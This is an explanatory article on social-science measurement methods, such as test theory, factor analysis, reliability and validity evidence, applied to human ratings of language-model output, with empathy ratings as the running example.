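# Social-science measurement methods for human ratings of generated text

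## How people rate generated text, and what makes it measurement

Human evaluation of generated text means asking people to judge what a language model has written. Researchers and companies use it to assess qualities that automatic checks can't settle, such as whether a reply is empathetic, helpful or well written, and they use the scores to compare models and train new ones. Researchers in psychology, educational testing and survey research have studied since the nineteenth century how to turn people's judgements into numbers and how to tell what those numbers can be used for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an emerging view in AI research that the field could fix its problems with evaluation by working more like social scientists.

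### The usual study

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, ran a typical study of this kind as part of a larger project. They took 101 Reddit posts in which people asked for support and gathered 593 replies: 290 from 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field, and 303 from three language models. They recruited 500 raters through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid study participants. Each rater read four to eight replies, each shown beneath the post it answered, and scored them for empathy and appropriateness on five-point scales without knowing who or what had written them. At least four people scored each reply. The human replies averaged 3.71 for empathy, and the three models' averages ranged from 4.14 to 4.20.

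Many studies are much smaller. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences. Among the papers that gave these figures, the median evaluation had four raters and 100 texts. Researchers most often used a five-point scale, usually with one question per quality. Almost as often, they showed raters two texts and asked which was better.

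Chatbot Arena is a public website that uses that side-by-side format. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log of about 1.8 million of these votes, cast between April 2023 and August 2024.

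A leaderboard needs one number per model, and votes only come in pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, bridges the gap. It gives each model a score θ and assumes that

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θa − θb)).

Two models with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons. The analyst looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, and the analyst can choose the units of the scale. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses the chess-rating convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. It also drops the "both are bad" votes before fitting, so the scores rank the models but don't measure whether people found any of them acceptable.

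Reiter's lecture *Human Evaluation* describes other ways to involve people, such as marking up individual errors, timing people on a task that uses the text, and measuring the text's effects in the world. In one trial that measured such effects, smokers received a computer-tailored letter, a fixed letter or a plain thank-you note. Six months later the researchers asked who had quit and checked the answers with saliva samples. The fixed letter did at least as well as the tailored one. Reiter regards ratings and rankings as the easiest kind of evaluation and possibly the least meaningful, but most researchers use them. Van der Lee and colleagues found only three papers in their sample that measured a text's effects in the world.

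### Qualities without an answer key

Researchers in translation and summarisation tried to create an answer key for whole texts. A person writes a reference text, and a program counts how many words and phrases the generated text shares with it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reviews some twenty years of criticism of this approach. The overlap may be low for a good text that is worded differently, or high for a bad text that means something else. The method works less well on more open-ended tasks, and replying to a message from someone in distress is among the most open-ended.

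Having several people write the answer key together might not help. In one study that Gehrmann and colleagues cite, people marked which sentences of a document a summary should include, and a majority agreed on an average of 0.6 sentences per document.

Researchers check their automatic scores against human ratings and treat the ratings as the truth, a habit that Gehrmann and colleagues criticise. If a rater gives a reply a 2 for empathy, researchers have no other record that could show the 2 is a mistake. People still use the average ratings to decide which system is better. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 studies that compared ChatGPT with clinicians and found a large advantage for ChatGPT, of 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. But of the 15 studies in their full review,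 14 measured empathy with methods that nobody had validated, and eight of those used a single question with a 1-to-5 scale. One asked how "empathetic or friendly" a response was; another asked about "the empathy or bedside manner provided". A brisk, cheerful reply can be friendly without being empathetic, so a rater could be answering either half of such a question.

### Six invented replies

The data in this table are invented, and the table is small enough to work through by hand. Three raters scored the empathy of six replies to distressed users, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). System A wrote replies 1 to 3 and system B wrote replies 4 to 6.

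| Reply | System | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.00 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 6 | B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |

System A's nine scores add up to 37, a mean of 4.11, and System B's add up to 20, a mean of 2.22. The means differ by 1.89 points, and every rater scored all of A's replies above all of B's.

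Empathy is the *construct* here, meaning a quality that nobody can observe directly and that researchers have to infer from something else. Each reply is a *text* and each person a *rater*. The question the raters answer, "How empathetic is this reply?", is an *item*. (Papers on language technology often use "item" for the text itself, which causes confusion when they borrow from psychology.) The *instrument* is the whole procedure that produces the numbers, including the item, the instructions, the five-point scale, the three raters and the decision to average. Replacing Rater 3 with somebody else would therefore change the instrument slightly.

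*Reliability* is how consistent scores would be if someone repeated the measurement with other raters, items or occasions. *Validity* is how well evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct for a stated use. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the textbook rule that high validity requires high reliability, but high reliability does not guarantee high validity. If the three raters had privately agreed to ignore empathy and score by word count, their scores would match almost perfectly, as would those of any other raters who followed the same rule. The scores would be reliable, but they would measure length instead of empathy.

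### Observed score, true score and error

The standard model of such scores goes back to a paper on the marking of student essays that the economist Francis Edgeworth read in 1888. Astronomers already had a theory of why repeated sightings of a planet differ. They assumed that the planet has one position and that small accidental errors, which tend to cancel out, affect each sighting. Edgeworth proposed treating essay marks the same way, taking "the mean judgment of competent critics as the true judgment" and counting departures from it as errors (quoted in Borsboom, 2005, *True scores*). In *Problems in Probabilities*, Edgeworth says the aim was to estimate how far examination results depend on which of several equally competent examiners happens to mark the work. The same concern applies to ratings of generated text, which may depend on who is hired to rate it.

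In its modern form, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out in 1968, the model reads

X = T + E,

where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Everything depends on what T means. *Item Response Theory* (2021) gives the definition: T is the average score over an infinite number of independent repetitions of the same test, on the assumption that the person tested remembers nothing from one to the next. Lord and Novick borrowed a picture of this from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Ask a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, wash his brain, ask again, and carry on until you have the proportion of times he answers yes. Nobody can run the procedure, of course. The true score is an average over imagined repetitions.

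Error is then the remainder, E = X − T, and it averages to zero because of how Lord and Novick defined T. The astronomers had to assume that their accidental errors cancelled out, and could have been wrong, but in the classical model this is true by definition, so no set of ratings could contradict it.

The model also gives reliability a formula:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X.

Reliability is the share of the spread in observed scores that comes from real differences in true score. It depends on the texts as well as on the raters. If you kept only system A's replies, the reply means would run from 3.67 to 4.67 instead of from 1.67 to 4.67. The raters would be just as careful, but reliability would fall because the same amount of error would make up more of the smaller spread. Researchers cannot calculate reliability from a single round of scores, because they cannot tell how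 much of one observed score (X) is true score (T). They need repeated measurements of some kind, plus assumptions about what the repetitions have in common.

The true score of a generated text depends on which repetition one imagines. If Rater 3 scored reply 1 over and over, with a wiped memory each time, the average would be a true score. If a new rater from some large pool scored reply 1 each time, the average would also be a true score, and quite possibly a higher one, since Rater 3 never scored any reply above either of the other raters. Rater 3's strictness is part of T under the first definition but counts as error under the second. The model allows either definition, so the researcher has to choose based on whether the conclusion is supposed to hold for these three people or for raters in general.

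A true score need not be the truth about a text. If all raters give an extra half point for length, averaging endless repeated ratings will not remove the half point, because it is part of T. Random error can also pull the true score away from the construct. Suppose reply 1 deserves a 5, the top of the scale. A lapse of attention can only lower its score, so the average over infinitely many repetitions is below 5. Some writers use "true score" to mean a text's standing on the construct itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), which applies measurement theory to generated text, uses the term this way and divides the difference between the true and observed scores into random and systematic error. That division is sensible, but under Lord and Novick's definition the systematic error is part of T, so neither averaging nor a high reliability figure will reveal it.

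### Rating as a kind of survey

Test theory is more useful for analysing scores than for understanding the people who give them. Survey methodologists study those people. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that collecting labels for AI systems is similar enough to running a survey that lessons from survey research apply. A labeller, like someone filling in a web survey, reads a prompt and picks from a fixed set of answers. The question may be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which of these responses is most helpful?).

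Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that surveys and labelling differ. Survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when the questions run out, whereas labellers make much the same judgement repeatedly, often until they choose to stop. Respondents mostly report on themselves, while labellers mostly judge something outside themselves. Researchers use surveys to estimate something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while AI developers usually collect labels to train a model to predict labels for new cases. Eckman and colleagues think both methods need answers that capture what the person actually judges, and people who represent the population whose judgement matters.

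The difference between reporting on oneself and judging an object strikes me—

more than the others do—as the one with consequences for evaluation. A person asked about their own health insurance is the best authority on the answer. A rater has no such standing on the empathy of a reply, unless the researcher has defined empathy as the impression the reply makes on that rater. An evaluation also draws two samples where an opinion poll draws one. The invented study has three raters, standing in for some larger group of people, and three replies per system, standing in for everything that system might write.

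### What the gap would have to rest on

System A leads by 1.89 points. Before concluding that A is more empathetic, we would need to know that the lead holds with other raters and replies, and three replies per system is very few. The two systems would also need to have answered comparable messages. If A had answered people upset about a delayed train and B had answered people in mourning, the gap might reflect the difference in messages. Gueorguieva and colleagues avoided this problem by having each model answer the same 101 posts.

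Raters would have to hold both systems to the same standard, which is hard if they score them at different times. Chen and colleagues looked at Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from the start. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Arena doesn't collect scores from 1 to 5, but such a score is an absolute judgment, like a "both are bad" vote, so a system rated in 2023 could plausibly score higher than an equally good one rated in 2024.

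Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 83–90% of the model replies in their first study fitted a single template, built from paraphrase, validation and advice in a fairly fixed order. That template may be what empathy looks like in writing, or raters who each see a handful of replies may like the pattern but would tire of it by the twentieth. The mean scores fit both explanations, so they don't show what raters are responding to. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite experiments in which people rated replies as less empathic when told that an AI had written them, so a rating can change even when the text stays the same.

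Users and researchers can disagree completely. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a trial of exercise-coaching chatbots in which some participants rated the deliberately unempathetic chatbot as the most empathetic. The researchers thought the difference was abundantly clear, and a language model that scored 237 of the conversations also rated that chatbot significantly lower. Whether those participants were wrong depends on how the construct is defined. They probably misjudged empathy if it is something a text expresses, but if it is something the user feels, it is hard to see how the researchers could overrule them.

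In all 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, observers who had not asked the original question judged empathy. The three invented raters are observers too, so their scores of 4.11 and 2.22 measure how the replies look to someone who is not in distress. Those scores would support a claim about comfort to the users only with evidence that observers' ratings correlate with users' comfort.

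## Defining the quality and writing the questions

Researchers who evaluate generated text often use one name for several qualities and several names for one quality. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) searched 578 papers presented at the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 that reported a human evaluation. (This is David Howcroft; Alastair Howcroft led the review of medical chatbots mentioned earlier.) Those 165 papers reported 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 names. Using whatever definitions and rater questions the papers gave, the team sorted the names into 71 criteria that it considered distinct.

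Even the figure of 71 is uncertain. The papers gave no definition in 279 of the 478 cases and omitted the question that raters answered in 311, so the team often had to guess. In a trial on ten other papers, nine team members working alone reached an agreement of only 0.12 on the criteria (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Pairs who had to settle on a joint answer reached 0.19. The team revised its instructions once more before the final count. The team members were specialists who had the full papers, and a rater who sees only the word "fluency" beside a five-point scale has much less information.

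Fluency is one of the worst cases of inconsistent definition. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) quotes three definitions of it from papers published in 2020. The first is only "judging the question fluency", the second requires grammatical and well-formed text, and the third requires correct grammar and correct logic. "The moon signed the lease before it was born" meets the second definition but not the third.

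Belz and colleagues propose a catalogue of 114 standard criteria, drawn from three surveys covering 933 evaluations. To place an evaluation in the catalogue, they ask what makes one system count as better than another. In one study eight people booked flights by talking to a system, and in another 200 people carried out web searches. In both studies the better system was the one that let users finish sooner, so both measured task completion speed. If a paper's name for a quality, its definition and its rater question don't match, Belz and colleagues go by the question, because that is what the raters answered.

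The catalogue records what researchers have measured, and its makers expect to add to it, but it can't determine what researchers ought to measure. Its sorting rules treat judging a reply against the message it answers and measuring the reply's effect on the user's emotions as different kinds of evaluation. The researchers and participants in the exercise-coaching trial disagreed along roughly these lines, and a standard name would have made the disagreement clear to them without resolving it.

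### From a word to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The *background concept* is the whole range of things people mean by a word. The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition a researcher chooses from that range, including what to look for in the world. Researchers then turn that definition into *measurement instruments*, which produce the *measurements*.

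The background concept of empathy in a reply is very broad. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, report that laypeople tend to define a doctor's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians put more weight on their own emotional experience. Neither idea transfers easily to a single written reply from a chatbot. A researcher might define the systematized concept as the extent to which a reply identifies what the person feels, connects the feeling to what happened, and expresses concern. The instrument could then consist of one statement about each of those parts, a five-point agreement scale, three raters who read the original message first, and a rule for averaging their answers to produce the measurements.

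The invented study of six replies skipped the second level, so each rater had to supply their own definition of empathy. Rater 3 scored every reply one point below Rater 1. Rater 3 may be stricter, or may think empathy requires something that all six replies lacked, and the scores would be the same either way. Wallach and colleagues find the same omission in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Crowdworkers for both tests received only a general definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts as one.

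People who disagree about a score may disagree about the definition of the quality or about the rating procedure. One way to tell which is to imagine that the procedure worked perfectly, with every rater understanding the three statements about empathy and applying them correctly. Someone could still object that good advice is part of empathy, or that a program can't be empathetic whatever it writes. Those disputes are about the definition, and hiring more raters would not settle them. Whether three raters are enough, and whether to average their scores or take the median, are disputes about procedure.

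Wallach and colleagues work through a similar case with text that demeans social groups. Their definition lists patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and their procedure counts each pattern and adds up the counts. A disabled person might object to the definition because it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", while a bug that left one pattern out of the total would be a fault in the procedure. Wallach and colleagues want the definition written out separately, partly so that people who will never read the code can argue about it.

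Wallach and colleagues treat the choice of raters as part of the procedure, and it mostly is when the quality is defined in detail. But if a researcher asks raters to score "empathy" without defining it, hiring physicians instead of laypeople also changes what the word means.

### Causes and components

A definition has to explain how the concept "either causes or is defined by" things people can observe, as Wallach and colleagues put it. Psychometricians, who study how to measure psychological qualities, distinguish the same two cases.

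With a *reflective* construct, the quality causes the answers. Anxiety makes people worry and sleep badly, so questions about worry and about sleep both pick it up. In symbols, the answer to item i is

xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ,

where F is the construct, λᵢ is the item's *loading*, meaning how strongly it responds to the construct, and eᵢ is error. If F and the answers all have a variance of 1 and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. An item that doesn't correlate with the others probably measures something else.

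With a *formative* construct, the parts make up the quality. A household's socioeconomic status combines income, education and occupation:

F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where the weights w are for the researcher to choose or estimate. A pay rise increases the household's status without giving anyone a degree, so the parts need not correlate. The measure of demeaning text works in the same way, since a text that compares a group to animals may never mention disease. Dropping one of several reflective items costs some precision. Dropping a formative item changes the definition, and without the disease pattern a text that calls a group a disease could score zero.

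"Overall quality" looks formative rather than reflective once its components are listed. Belz and colleagues imagine a company choosing between two systems that summarise descriptions of holiday accommodation. The company wants summaries that are well written, cover the main selling points, contain few mistakes and come close to a set length. A summary can be well written and wrong, so there is no reason to expect these qualities to rise and fall together, and somebody has to decide how much each one matters. If the only item is "How good is this text overall?", each rater makes that decision separately and in private.

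Yet ratings of separate qualities often move together. Ruben and colleagues had 1,454 people each read one reply to a medical question and rate its empathy, quality and goodness, how much they trusted it, and how much they would like a doctor to reply that way. All five ratings followed the same pattern. Chatbot replies scored higher than physicians' replies by about one point out of five on empathy and about one point on goodness.

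The chatbot replies may really have been better in every respect, but the ratings may also show a *halo effect*, in which one impression of a text influences the ratings of its separate qualities. The ratings would then share a cause, the rater's general liking for the reply. It seems best to treat the overall quality of a text as formative and a rater's overall impression of it as reflective. High correlations between the items are then good evidence that raters formed an overall impression, but only weak evidence about the text.

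Empathy could be either. Ruben and colleagues also had trained assistants score 65 chatbot replies and 65 physician replies for 13 features, such as reassurance, validation and signs of haste, and then looked for features that varied together. An unhurried manner went with validation and reassurance in the physicians' replies, but with collaborative language in the chatbot's. A single underlying empathy should produce the same grouping whoever wrote the reply, so this counts somewhat against the reflective view. But hardly any chatbot reply seemed hurried (the average was 1.11 on a scale from 1, no sign of haste, to 3, the most), and a feature that barely varies can't correlate strongly with anything.

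### Building a scale with several items

Researchers measuring a reflective construct are usually advised to ask several questions, because the quirks of any one question then matter less. They write more questions than the final scale needs, ask experts whether the questions cover the definition, try them on a small group, and use factor analysis on a larger sample to see which questions belong together.

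Manakhimova, Macketanz and Möller followed most of this process in *Quality of Experience of German Machine Translation and Automatic Text Summarization* to find out which qualities German readers notice. They marked the errors in a sample of translations and summaries and, with help from linguists, wrote about 40 pairs of opposite adjectives for each type of text, such as simple–complicated. In a small pilot, participants rated texts on every pair and then said how useful each pair had been. The pilot cut the list to about 20 pairs. In the main study, 350 people completed the survey on translations and 425 completed the one on summaries. Each person rated three texts on every pair, using a seven-point scale that ran from one adjective to its opposite.

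*Exploratory factor analysis* extends the reflective model to several constructs at once:

xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + … + eᵢ.

A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between items. The researcher chooses how many factors to keep and what to call them. Manakhimova and colleagues dropped adjective pairs that had little in common with the rest or that loaded about equally on two factors. They kept eight pairs and four factors for each type of text. They named the translation factors precision, complexity, grammaticality and transparency, and the summary factors linguistic logic, complexity, clarity and predictability.

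In both cases one factor has four adjective pairs, one has two, and the other two have a single pair each. When a factor has only one pair, the analysis cannot reliably separate the factor from that pair's own error. The model's good fit is also weak evidence for it, because a four-factor model has 26 free values with which to reproduce the 28 correlations between the eight pairs. If text quality is formative, a pair that doesn't correlate with the others may still describe a real part of quality, and this method of selection discards it.

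An exploratory analysis can also pick up patterns that appear in one sample by chance. To guard against this, researchers use *confirmatory factor analysis*. They state beforehand which items belong to which factor, normally set the other loadings to zero, and check whether this stricter model reproduces the correlations in new data. In a second study, Manakhimova and colleagues kept only the pair with the highest loading on each factor and recruited 425 people for translations and 120 for summaries. The new ratings correlated with the old at around 0.8, so four quick ratings give much the same results with new people. However, the study could not confirm the factor structure because it used only one pair per factor.

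In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) later used the four pairs to rate 77 translations and 77 summaries by large language models, and added a separate good–bad rating for overall quality. The factors came from the output of older systems, including translations from a 2019 competition, and raters in the original study were told to ignore content as far as they could. A scale built this way will mostly miss factual errors in a fluent summary, a common fault in newer models. Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues add that their volunteers may have been younger and more at ease with technology than German speakers in general.

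*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on summaries of research papers, used a much smaller sample. After two rounds of pilots, 69 people with some background in machine learning or a related field each judged three abstracts that a person had written, a language model had written, or a model had edited. They rated how much they agreed with 18 statements, which produced 205 usable sets of answers. An exploratory analysis found five factors that accounted for 69% of the variance: trust, clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness. The conciseness factor is based on only one statement, that the abstract "has an appropriate length".

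Akpinar and colleagues assigned each statement to the factor on which it loaded most heavily and averaged the ratings within each factor. The trust factor included "The abstract is of high quality", so the trust score partly measures overall quality. The average also gives equal weight to a statement about bias, with a loading of 0.36, and one about trusting the research, with a loading of 1.02. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate, though in a small sample such values may also mean that the estimates are unstable.) The team then used the same answers to compare human and machine abstracts, so any chance patterns that shaped the factors also affected the comparison. They acknowledge that the sample was too small to adjust for things like participants' experience with language models. It was also small for sorting 18 statements into five groups, and nobody has yet reported a confirmatory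 analysis on new readers.

### What Cronbach's alpha assumes

Akpinar and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha above 0.8 for each of the four factors that have more than one statement. This alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, is the most common figure for the reliability of a scale with several items. For k items it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

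If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more the items rise and fall together, the larger the variance of the total and the closer alpha comes to 1.

The table of six replies can serve as an example. Suppose its three columns held one rater's answers to three items instead of three raters' answers to one. The columns have variances of 1.1, 1.9 and 1.1, which add up to 4.1. The totals for the six replies are 14, 11, 12, 8, 5 and 7, and their variance is 11.5. So

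α = 3/2 × (1 − 4.1/11.5) = 0.97.

Every score in the third column is one point below the corresponding score in the first, but this doesn't affect alpha, because alpha depends only on whether items vary together.

Alpha equals the reliability of the total score if every item reflects the same true score to the same degree and the errors are unrelated. A single construct is therefore an assumption behind alpha, and a high value doesn't prove it, although researchers often take it as proof. For example, a ten-item scale could have five items about empathy and five about spelling, with correlations of 0.8 between items on the same subject and zero between items on different subjects. Its alpha would be 0.85, above the 0.80 that many researchers call good, although the total score mixes two unrelated things. Adding more items of both kinds would raise alpha further. A low alpha isn't a fault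 when the construct is formative.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item scale for rating hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false, unsupported or misleading. The items form five pairs, each with one favourable and one unfavourable statement, covering factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to guidance. Each of 193 participants tried two of five commercial chatbots and completed the scale after each, giving 386 evaluations. Müller and colleagues report an alpha of 0.87, which barely changed when any one item was removed, and say that each item correlated reasonably well with the rest. They conclude that every item contributes to "a coherent underlying construct".

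They define that construct, perceived reliability, as the degree to which a reader judges the output to be correct, traceable to sources, coherent, openly presented and correctable. This definition seems to combine several separate qualities. A chatbot could easily be accurate, for example, without citing any sources.

The published correlations allow a rough check of whether a single construct explains all five dimensions. If it did, each correlation would be the product of the two dimensions' loadings. The correlation of accuracy with sources times that of presentation with guidance would then equal the correlation of accuracy with presentation times that of sources with guidance, because both products contain the same four loadings. The actual products are 0.72 × 0.48 = 0.35 and 0.54 × 0.42 = 0.23. Sampling error may account for part of the difference, but accuracy and sources seem to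 share something that the other dimensions don't, and an alpha of 0.87 doesn't show this.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a confirmatory factor analysis, given the scale to the same people twice, or compared the scores with an independent count of errors. They also have not tested *measurement invariance*, which here means whether the items work the same way across languages and groups of people. They point out that their participants had to include trick questions about things that don't exist. This widened the spread of scores, so alpha would probably be lower in ordinary use.

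Another gap is that the evidence of participants' understanding comes from the 47 students who ran the sessions, 87% of whom said the items were understandable. A pilot that asked participants to explain their answers might have caught a problem with "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize", which someone who noticed nothing false cannot sensibly answer.

### One question about empathy

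Medical researchers have mostly skipped these steps when comparing chatbots with clinicians, even though empathy was the outcome they most often measured in the studies that *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reviewed. Alastair Howcroft and colleagues list the questions that raters answered in their 15 studies. Besides the two already quoted, the questions include the following.

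| Subject of the messages | What raters judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid conditions | "the compassion of the response" | 1–5 |
| Autism | empathy "in terms of respect, communication, compassion, and emotional connection" | 1–5 |
| Outpatient reception | "consideration for the patient's perspective" | 1–5 |
| Lupus | how well the answer "conveys understanding and care for patient concerns" | 0–10 |
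| Patient complaints | "Empathy" | 1–10 |

A reply can show compassion for someone without showing an understanding of their point of view, and vice versa. The pooled advantage for ChatGPT combines answers to all of these questions. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the scores in the same units, but the raters still answered different questions. The choice of which quality to measure can even change whether clinicians or the AI system score higher. In one dermatology study, which the pooled figure leaves out, Li and colleagues counted phrases that expressed appreciation, acknowledgement or compassion. The clinicians used more of these phrases in total, but the AI system used more that expressed compassion.

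A single item also rules out the checks described above, because alpha and factor analysis both need more than one item. Researchers can still calculate how consistently raters score the same replies, and consistency is sometimes high. In *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, the study of autism in the table, the figure for empathy was 0.86 out of 1. Those raters had to combine respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection into one number. They evidently did so in similar ways, but readers can't tell how from the figure. In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots in response to temporomandibular dysfunction*, a study of questions about jaw disorders, experts could give only 0, 1 or 2, and the corresponding figure was 0.62.

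Single items are quick, and a rater who answers ten questions about each reply will rate fewer replies in an hour. One question is probably enough for something narrow, like whether a text is too long. It may also be enough if the researcher only wants the rater's general impression and reports it as that, rather than as a measure of empathy.

Details of how a quality was measured also tend to get lost as a finding spreads. Howick (2025), a co-author of the review, told general readers in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that the raters in the 15 studies had used "validated assessment tools", but the review found such a tool in only one study.

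That study used the CARE measure (Consultation and Relational Empathy), which has ten items and a total score from 10 to 50. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists, or 0.15 standard deviations, far below the pooled figure of 0.87. The gap may be smaller for reasons other than better measurement. The study drew on only four patient emails, all about multiple sclerosis, and used the older GPT-3.5, whose results in the other three studies of that model ranged from a large deficit to a very large lead. The CARE measure is also meant for one-to-one consultations, so the evidence supporting it may not apply to a stranger reading a chatbot's email.

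## Testing whether ratings capture the intended quality

Validity applies to a particular use of an instrument's scores, even though researchers often call instruments such as the CARE measure "validated". Wallach and colleagues therefore ask researchers to check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. They don't think anyone can say in general how much evidence is enough, though scores that inform high-stakes decisions need more.

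Showing validity in this sense requires an argument, and Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence that the argument can use. The table shows how each kind applies to the empathy scores of the six invented replies.

| Evidence | What to check | What would count against the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the question and the scores look reasonable to users, counsellors or colleagues | They find a reply that scored 5 plainly cold |
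| Content | Whether the question covers the whole definition and nothing else | The definition includes recognising what the person feels, but raters judged only friendliness |
| Convergent | Whether another, established measure of empathy gives similar results | Replies that score high on one measure score low on the other |
| Discriminant | Whether the scores differ from scores for other qualities | Empathy scores follow grammar scores as closely as they follow the other empathy measure |
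| Hypothesis | Whether the scores behave as existing knowledge about empathy predicts | Deleting the sentence that acknowledges the person's feelings leaves the score unchanged |
| Predictive | Whether the scores forecast something outside the rating task | People who received high-scoring replies feel no better understood than the rest |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores | A company trains a model on them, and its replies turn into flattery |

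Face evidence is the easiest to collect and the most subjective. A question that asks "How empathetic is this reply?" will nearly always pass a face validity check, because it names the quality it is meant to measure.

Convergent evidence can be hard to interpret. If two measures of empathy disagree, either could be wrong, or they could define empathy differently. Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing instruments that share a definition to find faults in the procedure. Noisy scores also weaken correlations, so a low correlation may only mean that the raters were inconsistent. For discriminant evidence, a correlation of zero isn't necessarily ideal. Empathetic replies are probably warmer than others on average, so an empathy score unrelated to warmth would also be suspicious.

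Unlike the other kinds of evidence, consequential evidence concerns the effects of measuring. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in the 1980s that these effects are part of validity. For example, using an empathy score as a training target could do harm even if the score is accurate.

### Two qualities and two raters

Raters 1 and 2 of the invented study gave the six replies similar empathy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. That correlation can't show whether they were responding to empathy in particular, because they rated no other quality. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two qualities by at least two methods and examining all the correlations together in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In studies of generated text, each rater can count as a method.

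Suppose the two raters scored a few hundred replies for both empathy and fluency. This would give four sets of scores and six correlations between them. The table below shows three invented outcomes.

| Scores compared | Separate qualities | Halo within each rater | Impression both raters share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, Rater 1 and Rater 2 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Fluency, Rater 1 and Rater 2 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
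| Rater 1's empathy and fluency | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Rater 2's empathy and fluency | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Rater 1's empathy, Rater 2's fluency | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Rater 1's fluency, Rater 2's empathy | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

In the column headed "Separate qualities", the raters agree with each other about each quality, and each rater's empathy scores are only weakly related to that rater's fluency scores. In the next column, which shows a halo effect, Rater 1's fluency score for a reply is the best predictor of Rater 1's empathy score, and a much better one than Rater 2's empathy score.

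A simple model explains why the last two rows matter. Write each score as

x = aQ + bH + e,

where Q is the reply's standing on the quality in question, H is the rater's general impression of the reply, and e is error. Let x, Q and H each have a variance of 1, let Q, H and e be unrelated, and let r be the true correlation between empathy and fluency. If each rater forms an independent impression, the correlations should be:

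- a² for the same quality and different raters;
- a²r for different qualities and different raters;
- a²r + b² for different qualities and the same rater.

Subtracting the second expression from the third leaves b², the share of a score's variance that comes from the rater's general impression. This share is about 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 in the halo column and about 0.04 in the "Separate qualities" column.

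The subtraction fails if both raters form the same impression of a reply, perhaps because both like a long reply or a confident tone. This shared impression also raises the correlations between raters, as in the last column. The same numbers would appear if empathetic replies really were more fluent, so correlations alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Expert ratings of summaries

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, built a table of this kind from SummEval, a public collection of news summaries. Seventeen systems had each summarised 100 articles, and three experts had scored all 1,700 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The correlations are Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. The rankings appear to order the 17 systems by their average scores.

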